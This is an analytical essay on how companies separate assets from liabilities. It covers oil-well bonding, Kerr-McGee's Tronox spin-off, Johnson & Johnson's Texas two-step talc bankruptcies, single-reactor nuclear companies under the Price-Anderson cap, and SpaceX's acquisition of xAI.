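New Mexico went further than Texas in July 2026, when its regulators voted to increase the financial security required for high-risk sites (Lee, 2026, *Oil industry frets over New Mexico plan to avoid abandoned wells*). During the proceedings, Emerick had questioned whether the plan was practical for the surety and insurance markets (Emerick, 2025, *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*). If sureties refuse to issue larger bonds, a rule meant to exclude companies with little capital could also exclude financially sound ones.

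The federal government, by contrast, has proposed lowering its bond requirements. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, raised the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. It later extended the compliance deadline from June 2026 to June 2027. In *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), it proposed returning to the old minimums. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, lists these as $10,000 per lease or $25,000 per state.

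The Bureau also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds, which had covered an average of 295 wells each. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that these bonds provided $671 per well. The changes were still a proposal in late August, when Groetzinger (2026) counted 15,822 public comments, 99.5% of them opposed, in *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*.

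## Separating assets from past injuries: Tronox and Johnson & Johnson

A large public company can't easily escape its debts by going out of business, as a small Texas well operator can, but it can separate its valuable businesses from the claims against it after the harm has happened. Kerr-McGee and Johnson & Johnson both tried this and ended up paying or offering billions of dollars. Legal scholars had debated from 1996 to 2000 whether companies of that size would try it.

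### The dispute over LoPucki's prediction

LoPucki accepted that the largest businesses had not usually made themselves judgment-proof. They could have, but insurance was cheap, the legal structures were a nuisance to maintain, and respectable companies didn't behave that way, so it was easier to pay judgments. LoPucki thought computers were changing this. A company that spreads its property among many entities has to keep separate records for each, and software had made that much cheaper. Some large businesses had already begun, and market forces were pushing their competitors to follow.

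The argument applies even to conscientious managers. If liability adds 5% to a refiner's costs and its rivals have escaped it, the refiner comes under pressure to copy them. Each company that does so makes the practice look more normal. LoPucki expected this to continue until tort liability had little force against anyone, and argued that companies could find a way around every legal remedy then on offer.

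The most extreme example in the article was an Exxon with no assets. It would sell everything it owned to separate financing companies, pay the proceeds to its shareholders and lease everything back. The refineries would run as before, but people injured by Exxon would have no company assets to seize.

White, in *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998), checked the prediction against Compustat, a database of the accounts of almost all American public companies. If LoPucki was right, large companies should have been pledging more of their property to lenders, holding fewer assets relative to their debts, or going without insurance. White concluded from the figures that LoPucki's story was "fictional". White also argued that a large company gains little by avoiding ordinary accident claims, since it usually has insurance and plenty of assets to cover them. Only mass injuries or very large statutory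 debts would make the effort worthwhile.

White's data are good evidence that large corporate groups as a whole were not getting rid of their assets, but much weaker evidence about how they divided assets and hazards among their subsidiaries. A public company normally publishes consolidated accounts, which add its subsidiaries' assets and debts to its own, so a group that kept its dangerous plants in subsidiaries with few assets could look as financially sound as one that did not. White also thought that few private companies could do enough harm to matter much to society, which is hard to accept given Kepone and the thousands of small operators in Texas.

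Schwarcz argued in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999) that selling assets at a fair price does not by itself protect a company from claimants. If Exxon sells a refinery for a fair price of $5bn, claimants can seize the cash instead. Exxon becomes judgment-proof only if it pays that cash to its shareholders. An unrelated buyer could in theory help a company deprive future victims of compensation and take a share of the gain, but Schwarcz doubted that many would, because they would risk bad publicity, extra taxes and even personal or criminal liability for a fairly small reward.

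Schwarcz accepted that deals between related companies were more dangerous, because only the company in control has to benefit. But such deals were an old problem, and Schwarcz argued that bankruptcy, corporate, tort and criminal law already made them not worth doing. This part of the argument is less secure, because Schwarcz conceded that people who control both sides of a deal are more willing to take risks. Theory alone therefore could not predict whether the practice would spread, so Schwarcz relied on data.

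Neither reply ruled out a large company separating its assets from its liabilities if it faced mass claims, controlled both sides of the deal and was willing to take the legal risk. Kerr-McGee began moving its assets a few years later.

### Kerr-McGee and Tronox

Kerr-McGee was an Oklahoma oil and gas company. It or its predecessors had also mined uranium on Navajo land, treated timber with creosote, processed radioactive thorium near Chicago and made perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, in Nevada. It had left most of these businesses by 2000 but still owed money for cleaning up the sites, and people living near some of them were suing over their injuries. The company that owed these debts also owned the oil and gas fields, which were worth far more than anything else it had.

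Kerr-McGee separated the two over about four years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Kerr-McGee creates a new parent company and moves the oil and gas business out of the old one |
| November 2005 | It sells some shares in the old company's chemical business, now called Tronox, to the public |
| March 2006 | It gives its remaining Tronox shares to its own shareholders |
| August 2006 | Anadarko, another oil company, buys Kerr-McGee for about $18bn including debt |
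| January 2009 | Tronox files for bankruptcy |
| December 2013 | A bankruptcy judge rules that the separation was a fraudulent transfer |
| April 2014 | Anadarko agrees to pay $5.15bn |

Tronox was a large producer of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, but it also kept the old environmental liabilities. It began by borrowing about $550m and passing the proceeds to Kerr-McGee, along with the money from the share sale, about $760m in all. It kept roughly $40m in cash. Kerr-McGee promised to reimburse some future clean-up costs, up to $100m over seven years.

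Tronox filed for bankruptcy less than three years after separating from Kerr-McGee. It then sued Kerr-McGee to recover the value of the oil and gas business, and the federal government joined the case. Tronox's creditors agreed to split any proceeds from the lawsuit, with 88% going to government agencies and clean-up trusts and 12% to people with injury claims.

Judge Allan Gropper, of the bankruptcy court in New York, found Kerr-McGee liable because it had meant to hinder or delay its creditors and because it had left Tronox insolvent without giving it fair value for the assets it gave up. Kerr-McGee had wanted to free its oil and gas business from decades of old liabilities, partly to make it more attractive to a buyer. A company may separate its assets to limit its liability for future accidents, but these debts already existed, so Gropper treated the plan as an attempt to put property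 out of creditors' reach.

Kerr-McGee replied that the investors who bought Tronox's shares and bonds would hardly have done so if it was insolvent, and that the housing slump had ruined it by reducing demand for paint. The first argument is reasonable, since the investors were risking their own money, but Gropper rejected it because they had lacked accurate information about the environmental debts.

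The claim against Kerr-McGee was nearly too late. Creditors generally had four years to challenge a transfer, and the oil and gas business had left the old company more than six years before Tronox went bankrupt. Gropper treated the 2002 transfer and the 2005 share sale as parts of one plan, so the four years ran from the later date. If Tronox had survived another year or so, the claim might still have been too late. A parent therefore has a better chance of keeping the assets it took if it gives its thin company enough money to last a few years.

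Gropper put the damages between about $5.15bn and $14.17bn, depending on how much Kerr-McGee could claim back as a creditor of Tronox. The settlement was at the bottom of that range. About $4.4bn went to environmental clean-up and claims, including nearly $1bn for some 50 abandoned uranium mines on and around the Navajo Nation. The injured people's 12% share was about $618m. The money arrived in January 2015, almost nine years after the spin-off.

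The attempt failed, but it may have been a reasonable bet. Kerr-McGee already owed much of the clean-up money, so its owners mainly risked legal fees and whatever the settlement added to the original debt. If Tronox had gone bankrupt later, the owners could have kept billions of dollars.

### The Texas two-step

People who had used Johnson & Johnson's baby powder and similar talc products brought claims alleging that asbestos in the powder had given them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around the lungs and other organs. The company denies that its powder contained asbestos or caused cancer. It has won most of the ovarian cancer trials, but a few of its losses were very expensive. In 2018 a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $4.69bn, and Johnson & Johnson still had to pay more than $2bn after an appeal.

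In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson tried to move the dispute into a bankruptcy court using a manoeuvre known as the Texas two-step. Texas law lets a company split in two, through what is legally termed a divisional merger, and choose which of the two gets each asset and each debt. The company that takes the debts then files for bankruptcy.

Johnson & Johnson's talc liabilities belonged mainly to its American consumer products subsidiary, which also owned brands such as Tylenol and Listerine. On 12 October the subsidiary became a Texas company and split into two companies. One took the brands and nearly all the other assets. The other, LTL Management, took the talc claims, about $6m in cash and a business worth about $370m that collected royalties. LTL then became a North Carolina company and filed for bankruptcy there two days after the split.

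LTL's most valuable asset was a funding agreement. Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company promised to cover LTL's talc costs, in or out of bankruptcy, up to the value of the consumer company, which was about $61.5bn. Suppose valid talc claims came to $10bn. The agreement made a very large difference to what claimants could collect:

| Arrangement | Money available for talc claims | Paid on $10bn of claims |
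|---|---|---|
| No division | Consumer business, about $61.5bn | $10bn |
| Division with the funding agreement | LTL's own assets, plus up to about $61.5bn | $10bn |
| Division without it | LTL's own assets, about $0.38bn | $0.38bn |

In the last row, LTL would be a thin company in the full sense, and claimants would get less than 4% of what they were owed. A court would probably reverse such a division as a fraudulent transfer, as Gropper did with Tronox. The funding agreement largely removed the grounds for that claim.

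Johnson & Johnson still had a lot to gain from bankruptcy, even if it expected to pay in full. Filing for bankruptcy stops lawsuits against the company that files, and the judge extended that protection to Johnson & Johnson itself. A plan that wins enough votes can bind claimants who voted against it, and under special rules for asbestos cases it can cover people who have not yet fallen ill. Johnson & Johnson wanted to fix the total it would pay and end the jury trials without putting its own business through bankruptcy. Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026) reports that critics objected to one of the world's most profitable companies using rules meant for bankrupt businesses.

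The delay hurt claimants. Talc trials mostly stopped from October 2021 until the summer of 2023, and some of the people waiting had fatal cancers. A claimant with a fatal cancer may accept less money to get it sooner. A funded two-step can therefore reduce what a company pays even when there is plenty of money to back the promise.

### Too rich for bankruptcy

The North Carolina court sent LTL's case to New Jersey, where Johnson & Johnson has its headquarters. The transfer was decisive because the federal appeals court for New Jersey allows a company to use bankruptcy only if it is in financial distress. In January 2023 that court ordered the case dismissed. It considered only LTL's finances, not the old consumer company's, and counted the funding agreement among LTL's assets. The agreement, which the court compared to "an ATM disguised as a contract", let LTL draw on about $61.5bn to pay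 its claims, so the court found that LTL was not in distress.

The ruling did not make divisional mergers illegal, but it left Johnson & Johnson in a difficult position. LTL had too much funding to qualify for bankruptcy, but if Johnson & Johnson had given it little, the division would have looked like Kerr-McGee's.

Johnson & Johnson then tried an intermediate level of funding. LTL filed for bankruptcy again about two hours after its first case formally ended on 4 April 2023. It had replaced the original funding agreement with a narrower one, in which the parent company's own promise applied only in bankruptcy. Claimants argued that giving up such a valuable right was itself a fraudulent transfer. The New Jersey bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July 2023 because LTL had enough money to avoid immediate distress even with the reduced funding, so the judge did not need to decide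 whether the claimants were right.

Johnson & Johnson made its third attempt in Texas. In September 2024 it announced that another new subsidiary, Red River Talc, had filed for bankruptcy with a plan worth about $8bn. The company had gathered votes beforehand and said about 83% of current claimants supported the plan. A judge rejected it in March 2025. Quartr's *Johnson & Johnson (JNJ) Investor Update summary* (2026), which gives the company's side, attributes the ruling to disputed voting practices by a key law firm. The judge also objected that the plan would have released Johnson & Johnson and others from claims without proper consent. ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight* (2026), which values the rejected plan at $9bn, reports that the company chose not to appeal and went back to fighting the lawsuits.

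Other companies have had more success with the same technique. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, put its asbestos claims into a funded company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina. The federal appeals court there makes it much harder to dismiss a bankruptcy, and in 2025 it again refused to dismiss Bestwall's. By then the bankruptcy had kept asbestos claimants from taking Georgia-Pacific to trial for nearly eight years. If LTL's case had stayed in North Carolina, Johnson & Johnson might well have kept its protection too.

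### Johnson & Johnson's position in late 2026

Two subsidiaries still hold the talc liabilities. According to Johnson & Johnson's quarterly report of July 2026, Red River has the North American claims over ovarian and other gynaecological cancers, while Pecos River has those over mesothelioma, along with claims by governments. The separation no longer gives the group much protection. After the third bankruptcy failed, Johnson & Johnson cancelled about $7.0bn set aside for a settlement in bankruptcy, but in mid-2026 it still had a reserve of about $3.7bn for talc and faced about 76,000 plaintiffs.

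Problems with the scientific evidence then put most of those claims in doubt. In two test cases, the plaintiffs withdrew the experts who were to testify that talc had caused a particular woman's cancer. On 22 July a federal judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why the remaining claims should not be dismissed. Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026) puts the number of people affected at about 69,000.

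Five days later Johnson & Johnson announced a proposed settlement of the ovarian cancer claims for $5.5bn, an average of about $72,000 per claim. The company would pay up to $3bn in 2027 and the rest no earlier than 2028. The deal depends on at least 95% of the remaining claims being included. Johnson & Johnson recorded a charge for the settlement in its third-quarter results but still described it as proposed.

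Cases outside the deal continue. The company has settled about 95% of the mesothelioma lawsuits filed against it, but Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer* reports that a Massachusetts jury found it liable for $1.9m in one of the remaining cases.

The proposed $5.5bn settlement is smaller than the $8bn or $9bn on offer in bankruptcy, so the claimants who opposed the Red River plan may end up with less. This does not show that the plan was generous, because it would also have settled future claims, and the company made the $5.5bn offer after the plaintiffs' scientific case had weakened. The lower figure also can't be attributed to the two-step, because Johnson & Johnson was negotiating outside bankruptcy by then.

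When Johnson & Johnson separated its consumer business as a new company, Kenvue, in 2023, it kept the talc liabilities and agreed to cover Kenvue's costs from talc lawsuits in the United States and Canada. The liabilities therefore stayed with the stronger company, whereas Kerr-McGee had left its old debts with the weaker one.

### Who was right

The two cases support LoPucki's view of what large companies are willing to do. Kerr-McGee was worth billions and Johnson & Johnson is one of the best-known companies in the world, yet bad publicity, which Schwarcz had expected to discourage such deals, deterred neither. Johnson & Johnson made three attempts, all covered by the press. White's belief that the problem was unlikely ever to become serious in the United States looks too confident.

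The two cases mostly support Schwarcz on what the law would allow. Both companies made deals with entities they controlled, which Schwarcz had called the dangerous kind, and courts used existing law to stop them. The mechanisms that LoPucki thought would end liability, such as cheap record-keeping and selling assets to outside investors, had little to do with either case. White had also pointed out that owners have stripped companies of assets for centuries when faced with creditors' claims, and Kerr-McGee's plan was a large modern example.

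But Schwarcz's conclusion that the law was already adequate is too strong. Gropper's ruling came almost eight years after the Tronox spin-off and depended on a generous reading of the time limit. Johnson & Johnson's outcome depended partly on which state's courts heard the case, and Bestwall shows that it could have been very different. Two famous failures are also weak evidence of how often companies succeed, since separations that nobody challenges, or that creditors challenge too late, attract much less attention.

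### Why known claims say less about deterrence

Most of the pollution was decades old by the time Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas business. The people who ran the creosote plants had already decided how carefully to handle the waste, and they probably did not foresee a corporate reorganisation in 2002. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States in 2020, the year before it created LTL. Dividing the company could not change how carefully it had made powder that people had already used.

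Separating assets after an injury mainly decides who bears a loss that has already happened. It affects care only if a company expects, while it is still choosing its precautions, that it will be able to escape later. Take the company in the Shavell example with $1,000m in assets, which can spend $4m to cut the chance of a $1,000m accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose it believes that after an accident it would have a chance s of moving $900m out of reach. It then expects an accident to cost it

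1,000 − 900s

million dollars. The precaution is worth buying as long as 1% of that amount is more than $4m, which means as long as s is below two-thirds.

A company would therefore skip the precaution only if it were quite confident, perhaps decades in advance, that it could keep its assets from its creditors. After Tronox, few lawyers would give it that assurance. An owner who puts the dangerous work in a company with $100m from the start doesn't need it. The owner's potential loss is limited before anyone chooses a precaution, and there are no existing victims whom the owner could be accused of trying to avoid paying. The courts' success against Kerr-McGee is a poor guide to how they would treat a partition made years before an accident.

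Old claims can still affect safety if the harm is continuing. When Tronox became responsible for the site, perchlorate from the Nevada plant was still seeping towards Lake Mead, which supplies drinking water to millions of people. How much more reached the lake depended partly on whether Tronox could afford to keep treating the groundwater.

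## Single-plant companies under the US nuclear liability cap

Kerr-McGee and Johnson & Johnson were trying to escape claims that had no legal limit. US law has capped nuclear power plant owners' liability for an accident since 1957, whether or not they divide their assets. From about 2000, many of them put their reactors into separate companies anyway.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but an accident could have ruined a utility or its reactor manufacturer, and insurers did not offer enough cover. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, explains that even a remote chance of a serious accident discouraged companies from taking part. Legislators also worried that victims might get nothing. To deal with both problems, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry could owe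 and arranged for money to be available up to that limit.

Today the money comes in two layers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the first is $500m of liability insurance for each plant site, the most that private insurers will sell. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country divide the rest equally, up to about $158m per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so the ceiling is about $16.3bn. For an accident at one reactor, this works out as follows:

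| Harm to the public | Site's insurance pays | Owed for each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4bn | $0.4bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10bn | $0.5bn | $100m | Nothing |
| $50bn | $0.5bn | $165.9m | $33.7bn |

In the $10bn accident, the company that caused it owes $100m, the same as the owner of any other reactor. Victims therefore depend very little on that company, and could still collect 99% of the money if it went bankrupt and paid nothing. But they might have to wait, because owners pay no more than $24.7m per reactor in a year, so paying $100m takes just over four years.

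The Act also places the cost of an accident on the reactor owners. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the owners' insurance and deferred payments cover whatever the supplier owes. Lawyers call this arrangement economic channeling. After a severe release of radiation, the owners give up most of their legal defences.

If damage exceeded the ceiling, Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The ceiling could well be too low. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports. The limit for a similar accident at one US site would be $47.8bn, because owners could owe the deferred payment three times. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say ordinary lawsuits might pay victims less reliably or more slowly.

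Reactors below 100 megawatts need much less cover. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Under the rules in force in early 2025, one insurance policy of at most $74m would cover the whole plant, and its owner would owe no deferred payments. The federal government would pay for harm above the policy, up to a total of $560m. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has been studying whether to require more cover.

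### Reactors move into separate companies

For decades most reactors belonged to utilities that also owned other power stations and transmission lines. State regulators set electricity prices to cover the cost of running the plants and eventually dismantling them. When states began to deregulate in the 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors or moved them into subsidiaries that relied on market revenue.

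Many of the new owners were limited liability companies, or LLCs. An LLC protects its owners much as an ordinary corporation does. Its main attraction was that its owners could take out the profits without the company paying tax on them first.

By 2004, 11 LLCs owned all or part of 31 of the country's 103 operating reactors, but not all of these LLCs were single-plant companies. Exelon Generation alone owned or co-owned 16 of the 31, so a disaster at one could expose the others to the company's creditors. Eight of the LLCs had only one or two operating reactors at a single site, 11 reactors in all. The LLC count also leaves out subsidiaries that were ordinary corporations, such as the one through which Entergy owned the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts.

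Entergy, an energy company based in the South, built some of the longest chains of subsidiaries. An LLC owned its Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, and three more companies stood between that LLC and Entergy. Only two subsidiaries in its north-eastern nuclear business had employees other than officers. This may have protected Entergy less than it seems, since a court held EES Coke's parents liable for running its plant partly because EES Coke had no employees.

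Entergy told Vermont's regulators that the structure let it separate different kinds of financing and investment and "better manage and control risks". Some states had required or encouraged utilities to reorganise, and the tax advantage was real, so avoiding liability was at most one of several motives.

Single-plant companies are still in use. Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Documents for Comment (as of 6/26/2026)* (2026) lists a proposed licence transfer involving Holtec Pilgrim, LLC and separate Holtec companies for Indian Point 2 and Indian Point 3.

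### The Synapse study

Schlissel, Peterson and Biewald (2002) argued in *Financial Insecurity* that these structures would let a parent company abandon a damaged plant. They described how a single-plant company could pass its profits to its parent while the reactor ran well. If the plant then had an accident or needed a very expensive repair, the parent could let that company go bankrupt and keep its other plants. Riverkeeper and the STAR Foundation commissioned the study from the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics.

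The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not limit how much profit a plant's owner could pay to its parent or lend to its affiliates, and Entergy had no written procedures for such payments. NRC staff had warned in 1993 that a company whose only asset was a reactor could abandon its duty to dismantle it. The commissioners rejected a staff request to begin work on new rules.

Veil piercing looked unpromising too. The NRC had tried to reach parent companies in two cases in the 1990s and settled both, conceding in the second that it faced a "substantial possibility of defeat" at trial. The owners of the Vermont Yankee plant submitted a legal memorandum that also said attempts to pierce the veil of a nuclear subsidiary were unlikely to succeed.

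The NRC was more confident about bankruptcy, telling senators in February 2002 that courts had let four bankrupt reactor owners keep paying for safety and decommissioning (permanently closing a plant and cleaning up the site). Schlissel and colleagues replied that those owners had other assets, which a single-plant company would lack. The NRC also admitted that after a major accident, a bankruptcy court could order an owner not to make its deferred payment.

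The study is convincing about what a parent company could do, but it has little evidence that separate ownership made plants less safe. It lists 14 reactors that shut down for nine months or longer between 1995 and 2000, some for more than three years, but none belonged to an LLC at the time. The list therefore cannot show that separate ownership causes such problems. It is good evidence that owning a reactor can become very expensive, which gives a company a reason to separate the reactor from its other assets.

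Two years later the NRC told GAO that it knew of no problems caused by LLC ownership and did not regard it as a concern. The NRC was still reviewing whether its rules for such companies needed to change.

### What a new owner has to show

Before the NRC transfers a licence, the new owner must show that it can afford to run the plant. It can do this with a five-year forecast in which revenue covers operating costs, or with investment-grade ratings from at least two agencies. An owner that can do neither must show that it could pay for a six-month shutdown.

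An earlier GAO report, which Schlissel and colleagues cite, found that these reviews had mostly increased confidence in the new owners. But it also found that the NRC had transferred licences to Exelon Generation using forecasts that both the NRC and the companies knew were inaccurate.

The NRC did not require parent companies to support their subsidiaries, though it could make a voluntary promise a condition of the licence. The promises varied widely:

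| Parent | Plants | Support promised by 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Entergy | Vermont Yankee | $70m in credit from two affiliates, with up to $60m from the parent behind it |
| Dominion | Millstone 2 and 3 | $150m from the parent |
| Constellation | Nine Mile Point and Calvert Cliffs | Whatever cash was needed to protect public health and safety |
| Exelon | 16 of its 19 reactors | Apparently none |

Entergy added the parent's $60m only after a witness for Vermont's public service department objected that the two affiliates had no physical assets. The affiliates could lend only if Entergy chose to give them money. The NRC had accepted similar credit from affiliates for Entergy's other north-eastern plants, none of which had a parent guarantee from Entergy.

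Funding for decommissioning is better protected. Nuclear Engineering International reported a cost of $300m to $400m per plant at the time, and said a new owner had to show that funds would be available by paying in advance, making regular deposits into a trust fund, or obtaining insurance or a guarantee. Money in a trust fund stays there if the parent later abandons the plant, and the amounts are far closer to the real cost than the bonds on Texas oil wells were.

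An owner cannot draw on the trust fund for ordinary safety costs while it is deciding whether to restart the plant, which can take a long time. Millstone 1 in Connecticut stood idle for 31 months before its owner closed it permanently. A guarantee worth $55m to $75m, the usual range for a six-month shutdown, might run out well before the owner decides. In July 2026 the NRC proposed more tailored decommissioning funding requirements for advanced reactors.

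An accident could also leave a wrecked reactor that its owner could not afford to make safe. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC has required separate insurance to cover that cost, now at least $1.06bn per site, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

### Who guarantees the deferred payment

An insurer pays the first $500m, so that money does not depend on the owner's assets. The deferred payment does, and the NRC requires each owner to prove that it could pay. An owner could do this with a bank's letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or figures showing enough cash flow to cover one annual instalment, which was $10m per reactor in the early 2000s. The cash-flow test did not require an owner to show that it could pay the full amount, then $88m.

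The NRC told a senator in 2002 that every owner used the cash-flow test. Its officials gave GAO a somewhat different account for the 2004 report. They said they had begun to accept another kind of proof from all owners in the late 1990s, at Entergy's request, and had not recorded the decision in Commission papers.

The new proof was a contract called a bond, in which the owner promises to pay American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that covers all US plants. Unlike the surety bonds on Texas oil wells, this bond is backed mainly by the owner. The insurers would cover up to three defaults, or $30m in one year, and then try to recover the money from the owners. Further defaults would reduce what victims received.

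The insurers therefore had money at stake, and they required each LLC to provide a letter in which its parent, or another affiliate with enough assets, agreed to make the deferred payment if the LLC did not. Schlissel and colleagues were right that the NRC did not require a parent guarantee, but their study does not mention these letters.

Unlike an injured neighbour, a bank can negotiate for a parent company's guarantee. Price-Anderson put an insurer between the reactor owners and the public, and the insurer protected itself by asking for the parent's guarantee. The cap probably made this easier, because a parent can much more readily guarantee $95.8m per reactor, the maximum in 2004, than unlimited harm.

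The letters' value depended on the companies that signed them. In its comments, the NRC said GAO agreed that all reactor owners could probably make the payments. GAO replied that it had taken no position on this and had not evaluated whether individual owners had enough assets.

### Why owners still divided their assets

The cap applies only to harm to the public from a nuclear accident. A parent company could still lose a great deal from a long shutdown, low electricity prices or a decommissioning bill larger than the trust fund. Nuclear plants also contain asbestos and toxic chemicals, which Price-Anderson does not cover. A separate company can shield its parent from all of these risks. The risks grew after deregulation, when owners could no longer count on regulated prices to cover unexpected costs.

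The timing fits this explanation. The cap was more than 40 years old when most of the LLCs took over their reactors, and it had not recently become less generous relative to other countries or industries in any way that would explain the change. The nuclear case shows that owners can still have other reasons to partition their assets when one kind of liability is capped, but it leaves open whether they would have divided them more aggressively without a cap.

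Sharing the payments may do more than the partition to weaken an owner's incentive to take care. In the $10bn accident above, the owner of the damaged reactor pays 1% of the harm. However rich that owner was, a precaution that prevented $1m of expected harm from such accidents would save it only about $10,000 in deferred payments. The precaution would also protect the reactor itself, which is a much stronger reason to take it. Beyond that, safety depends largely on the NRC, which can fine an owner or suspend its licence.

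A parent company with a large fleet has more reason to be careful. If one company owns 19 of the 95 reactors and guarantees the deferred payments for all of them, it pays a fifth of the total after an accident at any plant. Without those guarantees, if the accident were at one of its own reactors, it could leave that reactor's share unpaid, but it would probably keep paying for the other 18 as long as they were profitable.

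### What no accident has tested

Insurers paid about $71m for the Three Mile Island accident, which produced the largest claims so far. That was roughly half of the $140m then available in the first layer. Claims from a US accident have never exceeded that layer, so no owner has had to make a deferred payment. It is unknown whether courts would enforce the parents' letters, or what a bankruptcy judge would do if a single-plant company owed money to both lenders and accident victims.

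The most worrying possibility is that many owners run short of money at once. A serious accident could lead the NRC to shut other reactors of the same design for inspection, and their owners would owe deferred payments just as their income stopped. The law allows an owner to postpone a payment that would cause undue hardship, and Schlissel and colleagues expected companies with little capital to ask for postponements. A few defaults would barely reduce a fund drawn from 95 reactors, but a dozen owners asking for more time could delay compensation for years unless the government advanced the money.

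## xAI and Character.AI: AI companies kept apart from richer ones

AI companies have no equivalent of the fund that reactor owners share, so the people they injure depend on the company's own assets or on holding someone richer liable. xAI and Character.AI have each had ties to a much richer company. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Neither deal is known to have been made mainly to avoid paying damages.

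### How SpaceX bought xAI

Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before they merged. xAI had acquired the social network X in March 2025, along with $12bn of X's debt, and had since borrowed at least $5bn more. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI earned little compared with SpaceX and faced growing regulatory scrutiny after its chatbot Grok spread sexualised images. SpaceX bought xAI with shares on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250bn and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

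In an ordinary merger, two companies become one, which owes everything either owed. SpaceX instead used a triangular merger, in which the buyer creates a new subsidiary to merge with the target, and the target's shareholders receive shares in the buyer. The target's business and debts end up in a company the buyer owns.

TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) infers from Nevada filings and press reports that a temporary SpaceX subsidiary probably merged into xAI's holding company, which then merged into a new LLC under SpaceX. Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, mention Nevada filings that list SpaceX as xAI's "managing member". LLCs use that title, so the filings are consistent with a merger into an LLC.

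Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, citing people familiar with the deal, described three advantages. xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities would stay separate from SpaceX, at a time when European regulators were investigating the Grok images. xAI's lenders could not treat the deal as a change of control and demand repayment. xAI's shareholders would owe no tax on their new SpaceX shares until they sold them.

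SpaceX might have obtained the debt and tax advantages without keeping xAI separate. A credit analyst told Reuters that xAI's debt contracts probably treated SpaceX as an affiliate of Musk, so an ordinary merger might not have triggered repayment either. The tax deferral doesn't require a separate company, because US tax law can treat the two steps that TaxProf Blog describes as a single direct merger. Only the protection from xAI's liabilities clearly required a subsidiary. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that this protection is a key reason to buy a business through a subsidiary. But triangular mergers are so common that SpaceX's lawyers may have chosen one routinely.

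Unlike Kerr-McGee's separation from Tronox, the merger took nothing away from people who already had claims. xAI and SpaceX had always been separate companies, so people injured by Grok had never been able to collect from SpaceX's assets.

Reuters went too far in reporting that the structure protects SpaceX from any legal liability arising from xAI. Simon said more carefully that an acquired company's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. A parent can still be liable for its own conduct, as DTE's companies were at the Zug Island coke plant. If SpaceX's own staff decided which safety tests Grok had to pass, someone harmed by Grok could try to sue SpaceX over that decision.

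Regulators may also act against the parent company. In a draft prospectus, SpaceX warned that it could lose access to certain markets because of inquiries into Grok's images. The Jerusalem Post reported in April that it was unclear whether such a ban could cover all of SpaceX or only xAI.

### SpaceX takes over the borrowing

xAI's loans did not stay separate for long. The Primer Desk (2026), an analysis of SpaceX's filings, reports that the debt that came with xAI put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit line, a default that was waived on 2 March. That week the group drew a $20bn short-term loan and paid off the X and xAI term loans and xAI's 12.5% notes. The penalties for early repayment came to $1.16bn. In June, SpaceX replaced the short-term loan with part of a $25bn bond issue of its own, at an average interest rate of about 5.9%.

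The most likely reason is lower interest. The new rate would save about $200m a year on the $3bn of notes alone. Some of that saving came from SpaceX's stock market listing, which had just raised $85.7bn, and some came from giving lenders a claim on the whole of SpaceX instead of on xAI. Keeping a risky business in its own company makes borrowing more expensive, and the owners pay that extra interest every year, whether or not there is an accident.

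Investors had expected SpaceX to help xAI's noteholders, although the structure gave them no claim on SpaceX. The notes traded at 107 cents on the dollar before news of the merger and at 113.5 two days after SpaceX announced it. People injured by Grok have less reason to expect help. SpaceX cut its interest bill by taking over the loans, but it would make no similar saving by volunteering to pay xAI's damages.

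### Musk's plan to dissolve xAI

On 6 May 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The effect on claimants depends on how this is done. If xAI merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would owe whatever xAI had owed. If SpaceX dissolved xAI and took its property, then for a few years claimants could probably pursue SpaceX for the value of that property. If xAI only changed its name, it would owe the same debts as before.

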